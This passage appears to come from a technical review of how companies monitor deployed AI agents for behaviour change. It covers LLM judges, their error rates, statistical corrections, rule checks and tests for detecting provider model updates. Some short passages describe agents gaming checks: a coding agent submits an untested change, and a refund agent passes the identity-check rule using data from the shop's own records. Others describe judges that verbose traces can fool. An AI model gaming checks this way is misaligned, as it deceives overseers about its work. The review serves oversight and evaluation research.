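The researchers also compared harnesses while keeping the model the same. With GPT-5.4, runs in OpenCode and OpenAI's Codex differed in their choice of files on 93.0% of tasks. With Opus 4.6, runs in OpenCode and Anthropic's Claude Code differed on only 18.6%. Identical agents can search in different places, as the two Django runs did, so a company would need to align runs from the same harness to know how much of the difference comes from the harness. Some of the classifications also depend on which successful run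 serves as the reference. Switching the reference changed the rating for file choice in only 0.69% of comparisons, but it changed the rating for edit stability in 22.1%.

TraceProbe can also look for named patterns in a single run. It defines a "search loop", for example, as at least ten searches or file reads in a row without an edit or a test. This pattern appeared in 56.1% of failed runs and 41.1% of successful ones. It was about twice as common on hard tasks (67.6%) as on easy ones (34.2%), so a rise in search loops may only mean that users are asking for harder tasks. Another pattern, finishing without a recognised test, was slightly more common in successful runs.

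Fixed rules give the same answer every time. But some distinctions are hard to write as rules, so other researchers use a language model to label each step.

Gupta and colleagues at Amazon Web Services used Claude Opus 4.6 to label the tool calls in about 154,000 coding runs by 38 models. The labels included each call's purpose and whether it changed any code. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had identical success rates on SWE-bench Verified but tested their work differently. Opus 4.6 relied mostly on the project's tests in the later part of a run, while Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote and ran its own small test scripts for almost the whole run.

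The researchers also measured backtracking, which doesn't require a judge. At each point in a run, they compared the code with the closest of many known correct repairs and calculated the share of that repair still missing. Backtracking is how far that share is above its lowest value so far. If a repair has eight changed lines and the agent writes six of them, a quarter is missing. If the agent then deletes four of those six, three-quarters is missing and backtracking is 0.5. Averaged across runs, backtracking peaked at 0.047 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.014 for Opus 4.6.

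More backtracking isn't necessarily worse. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro deliberately undid a change, found a second bug as a result, and solved the task. The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of the model, because the harness encouraged tool use by giving Claude models a target number of calls but giving Gemini a general instruction. Two models from different companies probably differ more than two versions of the same model, so a routine update may be harder to see in these measures.

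### One signal with opposite meanings

A rise in an agent's error rate does not necessarily mean that the agent has got worse. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 64,380 public runs on SWE-bench Verified from 126 combinations of model and harness, and measured how error rate and other features related to success within each combination. Runs with fewer errors succeeded more often in 47 combinations, while runs with more errors succeeded more often in 48.

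The researchers suggest that harness design explains such reversals. A long series of steps after an error often means that the agent is lost if the harness lets it explore at length, but can mean that it is working steadily towards a repair if the harness is built around quick cycles of editing and testing. The meaning of running a test after an edit also varied. Shorter runs and less repetition were more dependable signals. They were associated with success in at least 88% of combinations, though the strength of the association varied widely.

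Chance could also produce an even split between positive and negative estimates if error rate had no real relationship with success. Ma and colleagues left out estimates close to zero, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Either way, a rule such as "investigate when errors rise" needs testing on the agent being monitored.

The harness also seems to matter more than the model for some signals. It explained 64% of the variation in how run length related to success, compared with 10% for the model's family. But there were 43 harnesses for at most 119 usable combinations, so some of the 64% is overfitting. When the researchers assigned harness labels at random, the labels still explained 33% of the variation on average across the features studied. The true gap between harness and model family is therefore probably smaller than 54 percentage points.

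If a company monitors one agent over time, an alarm rule may therefore stop working after the agent's harness changes. If the shop moves its refund agent to a harness that automatically retries failed calls, more errors might accompany better service. The shop would then have to work out again which signals predict a bad refund.

### Describing a difference in words

A PSI of 0.12 doesn't tell an engineer what to look for. A language model can read traces from two periods and suggest descriptions of the difference, such as "the agent now asks for a photograph before it reads the policy". A model asked to find a difference may well produce a plausible one even if the two sets came from the same agent, so the shop needs to test each description on traces that the model has not seen:

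1. Split the traces from each period at random into two halves.
2. Show a model the first halves and ask for, say, 20 possible differences.
3. Mix the second halves together, remove the dates, and have a model judge for each trace whether each description is true.
4. Compare how often each description is true in the two periods, with a correction for testing 20 of them.

If a description fits 30 of 200 earlier traces and 60 of 200 later ones, the p-value is about 0.03%, well below the corrected limit of 0.25%. The shop should also run the procedure on two random halves of its baseline (an A/A comparison). If the procedure often finds differences between the halves, it is unreliable.

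*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests such a description on a small scale. The researchers' software uses a language model to label behaviour with 10 main actions and 120 detailed categories. In one failed run, the labels showed a coding agent acknowledging that it should test its change, noting that it could not run the necessary server, and submitting the change anyway. The researchers then looked for this pattern in 32 runs and found it in four of the 16 failures and one of the 16 successes. The description is easy to understand and could guide a repair, but chance would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time.

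The same vocabulary can be used to profile an agent, though a fair comparison needs similar tasks. Gao and colleagues profiled 100 runs from each of three agents. Carrying out actions made up 29.5% of labelled behaviour for SWE-agent and 17.3% for HyperAgent. Both agents repair software, but their samples contained different problems, and the third agent solved mathematics questions, so the profiles reflect both the agents and their tasks.

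### The Agent Stability Index

Some monitoring proposals combine many measures into one score. Rath's simulation of agent drift, mentioned earlier, uses an Agent Stability Index made of 12 measures in four groups:

| Group | Examples of measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of responses | Similarity of answers, similarity of written reasoning | 30% |
| Use of tools | Which tools, in what order, with what inputs | 25% |
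| Coordination between agents | Agreement, messages needed to hand over a task | 25% |
| Limits on behaviour | Length of answers, new types of error, human intervention | 20% |

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. The index raises an alarm if it falls below 0.75 in three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

Rath does not derive the weights or the alarm level, and with these values the index can miss a complete change in how an agent uses tools. If all three tool-use measures fell to zero while everything else stayed perfect, the index would be 0.30 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.75. The alarm requires a value below 0.75, so it would not go off. The index is also a problem for a company with a single agent, because a quarter of it concerns coordination between agents.

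The evidence for the index comes from 847 simulated workflows. Rath describes modelling the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two Claude models, and the labels for correct answers are also synthetic. Yet in the limitations section, Rath discusses the data as if they came from real financial firms observed for up to 18 months.

Rath also reports as a harm that human intervention is about three times as common when the index is low, but this is circular because human intervention is one of the measures in the index. The paper is useful as a list of things to record, but it can't show whether the index would detect drift in a real agent.

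### From a difference to a violation

Distances measure how much an agent has changed, and harm can be unrelated to that. The population stability index for the refund agent's five tools makes this clear:

| Change in the refund agent | PSI of its tool shares |
|---|---|
| It looks up every order twice | 0.09 |
| It checks the customer's identity after paying instead of before | 0 |
| It skips the identity check in three runs out of 300 instead of one | 0.000007 |

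The first change adds a little time and the other two expose the shop to fraud, yet only the first comes close to the usual alarm level. Adding the order of steps to the comparison would reveal the second change. The third would still produce a tiny distance, because nearly all runs remain the same. Giving more weight to the identity check would help, but the shop would then be relying on its own knowledge of what matters, not just measuring distance.

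The shop can put that knowledge into explicit rules about required steps:

- Before every call to `process_refund`, the same run must contain a successful call to `verify_identity` for the same customer.
- The agent must read the current returns policy before it pays.
- A refund above $100 must have a human's approval.

Software can check every trace against these rules without a baseline, because a trace can break a rule whether or not the agent's behaviour has changed. An increase in violations is a change the shop already knows it cares about. Vasudevan and colleagues used checks of this kind on simulated patient cases and found broken rules in runs that had reached the right outcome. The checks also take little enough computation to run on all traffic, which helps detect rare events. Detecting a tripling of skipped identity checks takes roughly 2,300 runs, which a shop with 100,000 refunds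 a month handles in less than a day.

Rules still need maintenance. If an update renames `verify_identity`, the checker will report a violation in every run. If the shop starts to accept customers who have already logged in, a missing identity check may be legitimate. And many changes that customers would notice, such as colder messages or longer waits, don't break any rule. Distances are useful for finding these changes if somebody then reads the traces and decides whether they matter.

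An agent can also satisfy a rule without achieving the rule's purpose. Suppose the refund agent starts passing the email address and postcode from the order record to `verify_identity`. The details will always match, because they come from the shop's own records, and the trace will contain the required step in the right place. To catch this, the rule would have to check that the details came from the customer's message.

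## Can a model that grades traces measure change reliably?

A language model that grades traces, called a judge, can measure change in an agent only while the judge's error rates stay the same. If the judge becomes stricter, the agent's reported pass rate falls even though the agent works as before, and a judge that becomes more lenient can hide a real decline.

Companies use judges because most live requests have no known right answer. Software can check that a $48 refund exists in the payment system, but not that the customer was entitled to it. People can check this, but at five minutes per trace, reading 1,000 refunds would take one person two weeks. The shop's monitoring might therefore work like this:

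1. Software picks 1,000 of the week's 25,000 refunds at random.
2. It sends each trace to the judge with a rubric, a list of criteria such as "the agent applied the returns policy correctly".
3. The judge returns a pass or fail for each criterion, usually with a short reason.
4. The software averages the grades and plots the week's pass rate.
5. If the rate falls below a limit, the software alerts the team.

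Even when the judge detects a problem, later steps can fail to report it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a deployed agent that takes food orders. In 100 test conversations, its automatic quality gate reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge had written a note about a suspected bug in 125. Its rubric covered only the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmations and shopping carts under "brand voice". The gate didn't use the judge's scores and responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks.

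### How the judge's errors change the pass rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of good runs that it passes, and specificity is the share of bad runs that it fails. The pass rate on the dashboard is then:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the refund agent handles 90% of requests correctly, and the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%. The judge passes 95% of the good runs, which contributes 85.5 points, and 20% of the bad runs, which adds 2 points, so the dashboard shows a pass rate of 87.5%. If an update lowers the judge's sensitivity to 90%, the good runs contribute only 81 points and the dashboard shows 83%. With 1,000 graded traces a week, this drop would be statistically significant at the 1% level, although the agent hasn't changed.

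Multiplying out the formula gives:

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the original judge, this is (0.875 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75 = 90%. The divisor, known as Youden's J, is also the fraction of a real change that appears in the judge's grades. If the agent's true rate falls from 90% to 80%, the observed rate falls from 87.5% to 80%, so a ten-point drop looks like 7.5 points. To detect it, the shop needs about 380 graded runs of each version instead of the 200 it would need with perfect grades.

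Changes in rare faults are harder to measure. Suppose a judge flags 90% of runs with skipped identity checks but also 1% of normal runs. If skipped checks triple from 1 in 300 runs to 3 in 300, the share of flagged runs rises only from 1.3% to 1.9%, because most flags are false. A rise in the judge's false flags from 1% to 1.6% of normal runs would produce the same increase. The fixed rules described in the previous section are better for detecting this kind of change.

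The correction comes from medical screening, where doctors use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. People grade a sample of the traces the judge graded, and comparing the two sets of grades gives estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The paper also gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in those estimates, which simpler intervals leave out.

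However, an out-of-date correction makes the false drop larger. If the judge's sensitivity has fallen to 90% but the shop still uses 95%, it will estimate a true rate of 84% from the observed 83%. The false drop is then six points, compared with 4.5 without the correction.

### Do judges give the same grade twice?

Like agents, judges can give different verdicts between runs, even at temperature zero and with a fixed version. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each under these conditions, asking them to choose the better of two chatbot answers. On one standard test set, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts between repeats, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini's flip rate fell from 13.9% at temperature 1 to 7.9% at temperature 0.

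Random flips mostly average out over a week's traces. In Ayyagari's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro's flips never changed whether a model won or lost overall against the reference model. Switching judges had a much larger effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two Claude Sonnet judges ranked 18–29% of model pairs in opposite orders. A replacement judge that is consistently stricter is therefore a bigger concern for a company than a judge that gives inconsistent verdicts on individual traces.

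*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured such shifts on 1,498 chatbot answers and 1,498 summaries. Replacing the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised the average score on eight of nine criteria, by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li calls this a silent version update, although the two models have different names. Editing the judge's prompt had a larger effect. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose the lower score when in doubt reduced the average score on eight of the nine criteria, by up to 0.23.

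### Grading agent traces

Most of this evidence concerns short texts. An agent's trace can contain hundreds of steps, and a grade may depend on whether step 40 is consistent with something the agent read at step 3.

Recent model judges can match human graders closely when the rubric is specific. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) compared grades from GPT-5.5, set to reason at length, with human grades on 941 decisions about runs by Claude Opus 4.8. The grades agreed on 96% of decisions, and two runs of the judge disagreed with each other about as often as each disagreed with the human. *iPrefBench* (2026) reports 95.7% agreement between its judge and human graders on criteria for 100 phone-agent traces.

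Other tests found much weaker results on long traces. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) asked models to grade each step and find the first mistake. On the longest quarter of traces, accuracy was 11 to 22 percentage points lower for finding the first mistake and 4 to 13 points lower for grading individual steps. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), judges had to choose the better of two traces, and several did worse than chance once the traces exceeded 32,000 tokens. The gap between these studies is probably due in part to the task, since checking a stated criterion is easier than searching for an unknown error. Newer models may also explain some of it. If an update makes the refund agent's traces longer, it may also make the judge less accurate.

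High agreement can also be misleading. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time, a judge that passes every run agrees with humans on 95% of runs but would never detect a decline. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a judge with a rule-based check of whether an agent's answer was supported by its tool results. They agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces. Because the judge approved only 6.4% of answers and the rule 20.9%, they would have agreed on 75.4% by chance, so kappa was only 0.09. For *SkillForgeBench*, kappa was about 0.90, so agreement was far above chance. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.86 on one set of traces, depending on which aspect of the agent's work the judge graded.

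Human grades are not perfect either. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students decided whether phone agents had completed their tasks. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing the disputed cases.

A judge's reliability also depends on how much of the run it sees. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, added faults to correct runs of a simulated support agent. When a fault left the final reply unchanged, a small judge that saw only the customer's request and that reply couldn't detect it. The judge flagged 34–76% of these runs, but it flagged the correct runs just as often because the text it saw was identical. When Mohammadi gave the same model the whole trace and told it to check each step, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. If the refund shop's judge reads only the conversation with the customer,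 it can't detect that the agent has stopped calling `verify_identity`.

### When the agent changes and the judge does not

A company can keep its judge unchanged and still get a false result, because the judge's error rates depend on the traces it grades. Suppose an update makes the refund agent explain its decisions at greater length, quoting the returns policy even when it has misapplied it. These explanations lead the judge to pass more wrong decisions, and its specificity falls from 80% to 60%. If the agent still handles 90% of requests correctly, the success rate on the dashboard rises from 87.5% to 89.5%. If the true rate falls to 87%, the dashboard still shows a slight rise, to 87.9%.

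Several known biases in judge models could produce this effect. *Aligning Agents via Planning* found that judges tend to treat more tool use as more helpful, so irrelevant calls could raise an agent's grade. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists a preference for longer traces and a failure to notice invented tools or wrong inputs. Ayyagari cites research from 2024 in which models recognised and preferred their own outputs, but that doesn't show how strong the preference is in current models. If this preference persists, moving the refund agent to the judge's model family would raise the agent's grades without improving its work.

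*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge can rank two models in the wrong order when it grades one more accurately than the other. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, had a Youden's J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is barely better than guessing. Its raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

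The two models come from different companies, so an ordinary update to one agent would probably cause a smaller mismatch. But a company that replaces its agent's model makes the same kind of comparison. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each version and checking whether the two values differ, which requires human grades for the new version as well as the old one. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes reporting a range instead of a single corrected rate when the human-graded traces do not cover the agent in question, but has not yet tested its procedure with live judges.

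### Was it the agent or the judge?

Li proposes using a fixed set of human-graded examples to find out whether the judge has changed. For the refund agent, the method would work as follows:

1. Before monitoring starts, people grade 200 traces, and the shop records how far the judge's grades are from theirs.
2. After every fifth live trace, the current judge regrades one of the 200, chosen at random.
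3. One betting test, of the kind described earlier, watches the gap between the judge's grades and the human ones. Another watches the live grades for a decline.
4. If the first test raises an alarm before the second, or within the next 300 live traces, the shop blames the judge. If only the second does, the shop blames the agent.

The reference traces never change, so a worse agent cannot affect the first test. Li tested the method in simulations with the chatbot answers and summaries. It detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs with chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 with summaries, typically after about 500 items. The stricter prompt was a harder test because it also lowered the live grades. The method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs with chatbot answers and in all 120 with summaries.

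The method can give the wrong answer if the reference set is too small or is regraded too rarely. In one test, the reference set had 50 chatbot answers, and one was regraded after every 20 live items. The method attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed, because the test on live items finished before the test on the reference set. This experiment used a larger, artificial shift and a waiting period of 50 items. Li also tried a rolling significance test that is repeated after every new item, which he describes as standard practice. It raised false alarms in 75% of runs in which neither the chatbot answers nor the judge had changed.

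The method can miss some changes in the judge because the reference traces come from the old agent. If the judge becomes less accurate only on the new agent's longer explanations, its grades on the 200 old traces stay the same. If the judge and the agent both change, the method usually detects only the judge's change. The shop then has to read new traces to find out whether the agent changed too.

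### Combining many judge grades with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, uses a small number of fresh human grades to correct a large number of judge grades:

estimated rate = judge's rate on all traces + (human rate − judge's rate on the traces that both graded)

Suppose the judge grades 5,000 of this week's refunds and passes 87.5%. Staff also grade a random 200 of them and pass 89%, while the judge passes 86% of the same 200. The judge is three points too strict on this sample, so the estimated pass rate is 87.5 + 3 = 90.5%.

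A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight, λ:

estimated rate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on all traces − judge's rate on the traces that both graded)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method. PPI++ sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. For a judge that is little better than guessing, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human grades. For the shop's original judge, the best value is about 0.6.

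*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the uncertainty of the original method. Using it and the matching formulas for the other methods, the shop's 200 human grades and 5,000 judge grades give these results at a true rate of 90%:

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human grades only | ±4.2 points |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | ±4.6 points |
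| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.6 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.1 points |

PPI++ makes the 200 human grades as informative as about 360. With 200 human grades from before an update and 200 from after, the shop could reliably detect a fall of about seven points, compared with ten from human grades alone. This gain is useful, but even with thousands of judge grades, detecting a three-point fall would still take many more human grades than most shops could collect in a week.

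The correction for sensitivity and specificity does worse than human grades alone because the judge isn't accurate enough. At a true rate of 90%, the correction helps only if the judge is right on about 93% of both good and bad runs, according to Lee and colleagues' formula. None of the seven judges they tested on comparisons of chatbot answers was accurate enough at any true rate, though one was accurate enough on an easier test set. However, the correction lets the shop reuse the same human grades every week, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

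Lee and colleagues also describe a different problem, which comes from reusing old human grades in prediction-powered inference. The original judge is 2.5 points too strict when the true rate is 90%, but accurate when it is 80%, because its two kinds of error then cancel. If the true rate falls to 80% and the shop still adds the old 2.5 points, it estimates 82.5% and understates the decline. Having people grade a new random sample of traces avoids this, and the resulting estimate is valid whether the agent, the judge or both have changed.

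The traces have to be chosen at random because staff who read traces usually start with complaints, and a sample of complaints would make the agent look much worse than it is. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most methods of this kind assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results. If the shop deliberately samples difficult cases more often, it has to record the probability of choosing each trace and weight the results accordingly.

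### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | What it protects against | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the judge's version and prompt | Updates to the judge | New kinds of output from the agent | Little, until the provider retires the version |
| Regrade old traces with the new judge | Different judges in the two periods | A judge that reads the new agent less accurately | Judge fees and storage of full traces |
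| Regrade a fixed human-graded set | Unnoticed changes in the judge | New kinds of output from the agent | About 200 human grades once, plus regular judge fees |
| Collect fresh human grades each period | Changes in the agent, the judge or both | Small changes | About 17 hours a week for 200 traces |

Regrading with a model is cheap compared with human grading. Li estimates that Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $0.00156 to grade a text of about 600 tokens. At that rate, grading a trace of 30,000 tokens would cost about 8 cents, and regrading 10,000 of them would cost about $800. Human grades are the main expense, so a company has to decide how many it can afford. Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated and human-checked monitoring as an open question.

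Keeping the judge on one version only postpones the problem, because providers retire old models. Ayyagari planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older Gemini Pro version, but the cloud platform withdrew the older one during the study. A company that knows a retirement date can run the old judge and its replacement on the same traces for a few weeks beforehand.

Adding the average difference between the judges to the new judge's results is unreliable because the difference changes with the true rate. Suppose the new judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. At a true rate of 90%, it gives a rate of 84%, compared with 87.5% from the old judge, so the shop adds 3.5 points. If the true rate later falls to 80%, the adjusted figure is 81.5%, but the old judge would have given 80%. The shop should therefore regrade the baseline with the new judge and have people grade enough traces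 to estimate the new judge's error rates. If it has deleted the traces and kept only the old scores, perhaps to protect customers' privacy, it must start a new baseline.

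## Can a customer tell that the provider has changed the model?

Customers can often detect a change in the model behind their agent, sometimes for less than a dollar a year. But the cheapest tests depend on data and settings that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to withdraw. Detecting a change also does not show that the agent now does its work worse.

### What a model name fixes

Each request that the refund shop's software sends to the provider's API includes a model name. Some names, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, refer to one fixed version. Others are aliases that the provider moves to newer versions, such as `chat-latest`, which refers to the latest model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* records four updates to `chat-latest` between late June and late November 2026, and recommends other names for production use.

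A model name without a date can be either an alias or a fixed version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-6` refers to a single fixed version, as do all undated names since that generation. In the previous generation, `claude-sonnet-4-5` was an alias for the most recent dated version.

| Provider | Fixed names | Moving names | Notice before retirement | Requests after retirement |
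|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weights and configuration stay the same | Short aliases for some older models | At least 60 days | Fail |
| OpenAI | A dated name refers to one version | `chat-latest`, updated regularly | At least 6 months for most models, 3 for specialised variants, sometimes 2 weeks for previews | Fail |
| Google | Stable models "usually don't change" | Names such as `gemini-flash-latest`, with 2 weeks' notice of a switch | At least 2 weeks for previews | Fail, or go to a newer model |

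The notice periods come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and the equivalent OpenAI and Google pages. OpenAI may give less notice for safety or legal reasons. It also gave only three months' notice for GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and does not explain on its page why the six-month minimum did not apply.

The shop finds out at once that it needs a new model if a retired name returns an error, but a redirect to another model is harder to notice. Gemini 3.7 Flash became generally available on 13 August 2026, and eight weeks later Google began sending requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's changelog contains no earlier notice of the switch, though customers may have received an email. If the shop's observability tool recorded only the name in each request, its traces would show the same model before and after. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates &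 Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, reports a similar plan to redirect Gemini 4 Argon requests to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December 2026, nine weeks after Argon's general release.

Behaviour can also change while the weights stay the same. Anthropic's promise does not cover the software that routes requests, the safety classifiers that screen them, or the code that samples words, and Anthropic acknowledges that updates to these occasionally cause minor differences. Providers of open-weight models can save money by quantizing a model, which means storing its weights with less numerical precision. A provider may also change the default reasoning effort.

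A change in how the provider processes inputs can also affect an agent's behaviour. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later, it fixed a fault in how both models received images, kept the same model names, and advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations. A refund agent that examined photos of cracked kettles could have started making different decisions that day.

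### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

Concern about unannounced changes grew in July 2023, when *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 became much better at it.

Critics objected that some of the measured changes were in formatting, not ability. For example, a test that runs the entire reply as a program will fail correct code if the model starts putting formatting marks around it. The result for prime numbers doesn't clearly show a loss of ability either. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the fall in accuracy to GPT-4 becoming less likely to reason step by step when told to. On an even mix of prime and composite numbers, a model that gave the same answer every time would score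 50%.

A formatting change can still stop an agent from working, because the shop's software may be unable to read the new replies. But the shop can fix that by editing its prompt or its software, without needing the old model back.

*ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT at shorter intervals, collecting its answers to questions from 21 benchmarks both monthly and daily. In November 2023, OpenAI introduced a "system fingerprint", a code returned with each reply that identifies the current combination of weights, infrastructure and settings. OpenAI expected its own updates to change the code a few times a year.

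The code was an unreliable sign of a model change. In a forum post, *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a developer describes sending four requests to `gpt-3.5-turbo` and getting one code three times and a different one once. Differently configured servers were probably running at the same time, so a new code could mean only that a request had reached another server.

### Comparing two sets of replies

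A customer can test for a change without any help from the provider by sending the same prompts at two dates and comparing the replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test of this kind, which works as follows:

1. The customer chooses about 25 prompts and sends each one about ten times, at a temperature of 1. The replies stop after 50 tokens.
2. At a later date, the customer repeats this with the same prompts and settings.
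3. For every pair of replies to the same prompt, software counts the positions at which both contain the same token. "The bank opened in 1972" and "The bank opened in London" match at four of five positions, if each word is one token.
4. The software compares the average number of matches within each period with the average between periods, using the maximum mean discrepancy described earlier.
5. It sets the alarm level by shuffling replies between the two periods.

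In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models whose output carried a hidden watermark. It detected small changes in numerical precision much less often. It also detected additional training more than half the time after only 42 steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, using Meta's published weights as the reference. Eleven gave a different distribution of replies. A 5% false-alarm rate would produce only one or two such results by chance. Some differed from Meta's weights more than a different model would have. Each check cost less than $1.

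The shop can detect changes over time without the weights if it has replies from before the change, so it should save the first set when it launches the agent. It can use its own refund requests as prompts, which makes the result more relevant than one based on Wikipedia.

If the weights are public, the customer can check for a change with fewer API requests. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that takes one reply per prompt from the API and typically 100 from a copy of the model that the customer runs. The test ranks the API's reply among the local replies by the probability that the local copy assigns to each. If the two models are the same, all ranks are equally likely. Customers of GPT or Claude can't use this method because they have no local copy.

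### Tracking token probabilities

Some APIs return the probabilities the model gave to the most likely next tokens, usually as logarithms called logprobs. These numbers contain more information than the chosen token alone. If the probability of "Hello" falls from 70% to 68%, a single reply will probably look the same, but the logprob will change.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, test for a change with a prompt that consists of the letter "x" and a reply of one token. They send it ten times in each period and calculate:

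S = average over tokens of |average logprob before − average logprob after|

Suppose three tokens have average logprobs of −0.40, −1.60 and −3.00 before, and −0.45, −1.50 and −3.09 after. The differences are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.09, so S is 0.08. The rounding differences described earlier make logprobs fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the method uses shuffling to decide whether 0.08 is unusual.

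To compare this method with others, the researchers made 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models by adding noise, removing weights or training the models further. They summarised the results using AUC, the probability that a changed model produces a larger test score than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Test | What the API must return | Requests in each period | Cost per year | AUC |
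|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text | 250 | $146 | 0.670 |
| 100 algebra questions | Text | 1,000 | $332 | 0.878 |
| Token probabilities | Logprobs | 10 | $0.14 | 0.915 |

The costs are for sending each prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1's prices, so collecting ten replies to a prompt takes ten hours. Tracking probabilities was about 1,000 times cheaper than model equality testing. It also reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, whereas model equality testing did so only when half were removed. The advantage of tracking probabilities over the algebra questions is less certain, because the 95% intervals for the two AUCs overlap. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning, a form of extra training that adds a small set of new weights. The largest model tested had eight billion parameters, so the results may differ for the much larger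 models that run most agents.

An AUC also doesn't determine how many false alarms a customer will get. With one request an hour, the shop can collect about 876 separate batches of ten in a year. If it tested each at the 5% level, it would expect about 44 false alarms from an unchanged model. Testing at the 0.01% level would reduce this to about one every eleven years, but would miss more small changes. The calculation assumes that results from different hours are independent, which is doubtful if a provider moves traffic between data centres for days at a time.

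Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues also monitored 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Their estimates for six of the providers ranged from 0.8 likely changes per service per year at Chutes to 2.2 at Fireworks. An outside observer usually has no list of true changes to check these estimates against, so some of the detected changes could be false alarms, and the method could have missed real ones.

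### Prompts with two equally likely answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that doesn't need logprobs. It searches for "border inputs", which are short prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's most likely output. These prompts can serve as a fingerprint because a slight change to the model can reverse which token is more likely.

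The method relies on a low temperature. If d is the difference between two tokens' scores, which the software converts into probabilities, the probability of the first token at temperature T is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

Suppose the scores are equal and a small update raises one of them by 0.02. The effect depends on the temperature:

| Temperature | Probability before | Probability after | Requests in each period to detect the change |
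|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.5% | About 157,000 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 88% | About 20 |

The last column uses the earlier formula for comparing two rates, with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. An ordinary prompt would not reveal the update. If one token scored five points above the other, the model would choose it almost every time at a temperature of 0.01, both before and after the update.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found border inputs easily for most of the services they tested. They report that their method costs a thirtieth as much as existing ones and performs about as well as the best methods that use logprobs. However, rounding differences can also change a model's output when its possible outputs are nearly tied. The shop would therefore first need to run an A/A comparison over several days.

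### What providers withhold

These cheap methods are becoming harder to use on the newest models. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found that only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned logprobs. The services that did included GPT-4.1, which OpenAI will shut down in January 2027. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does not return logprobs or let customers set the temperature.

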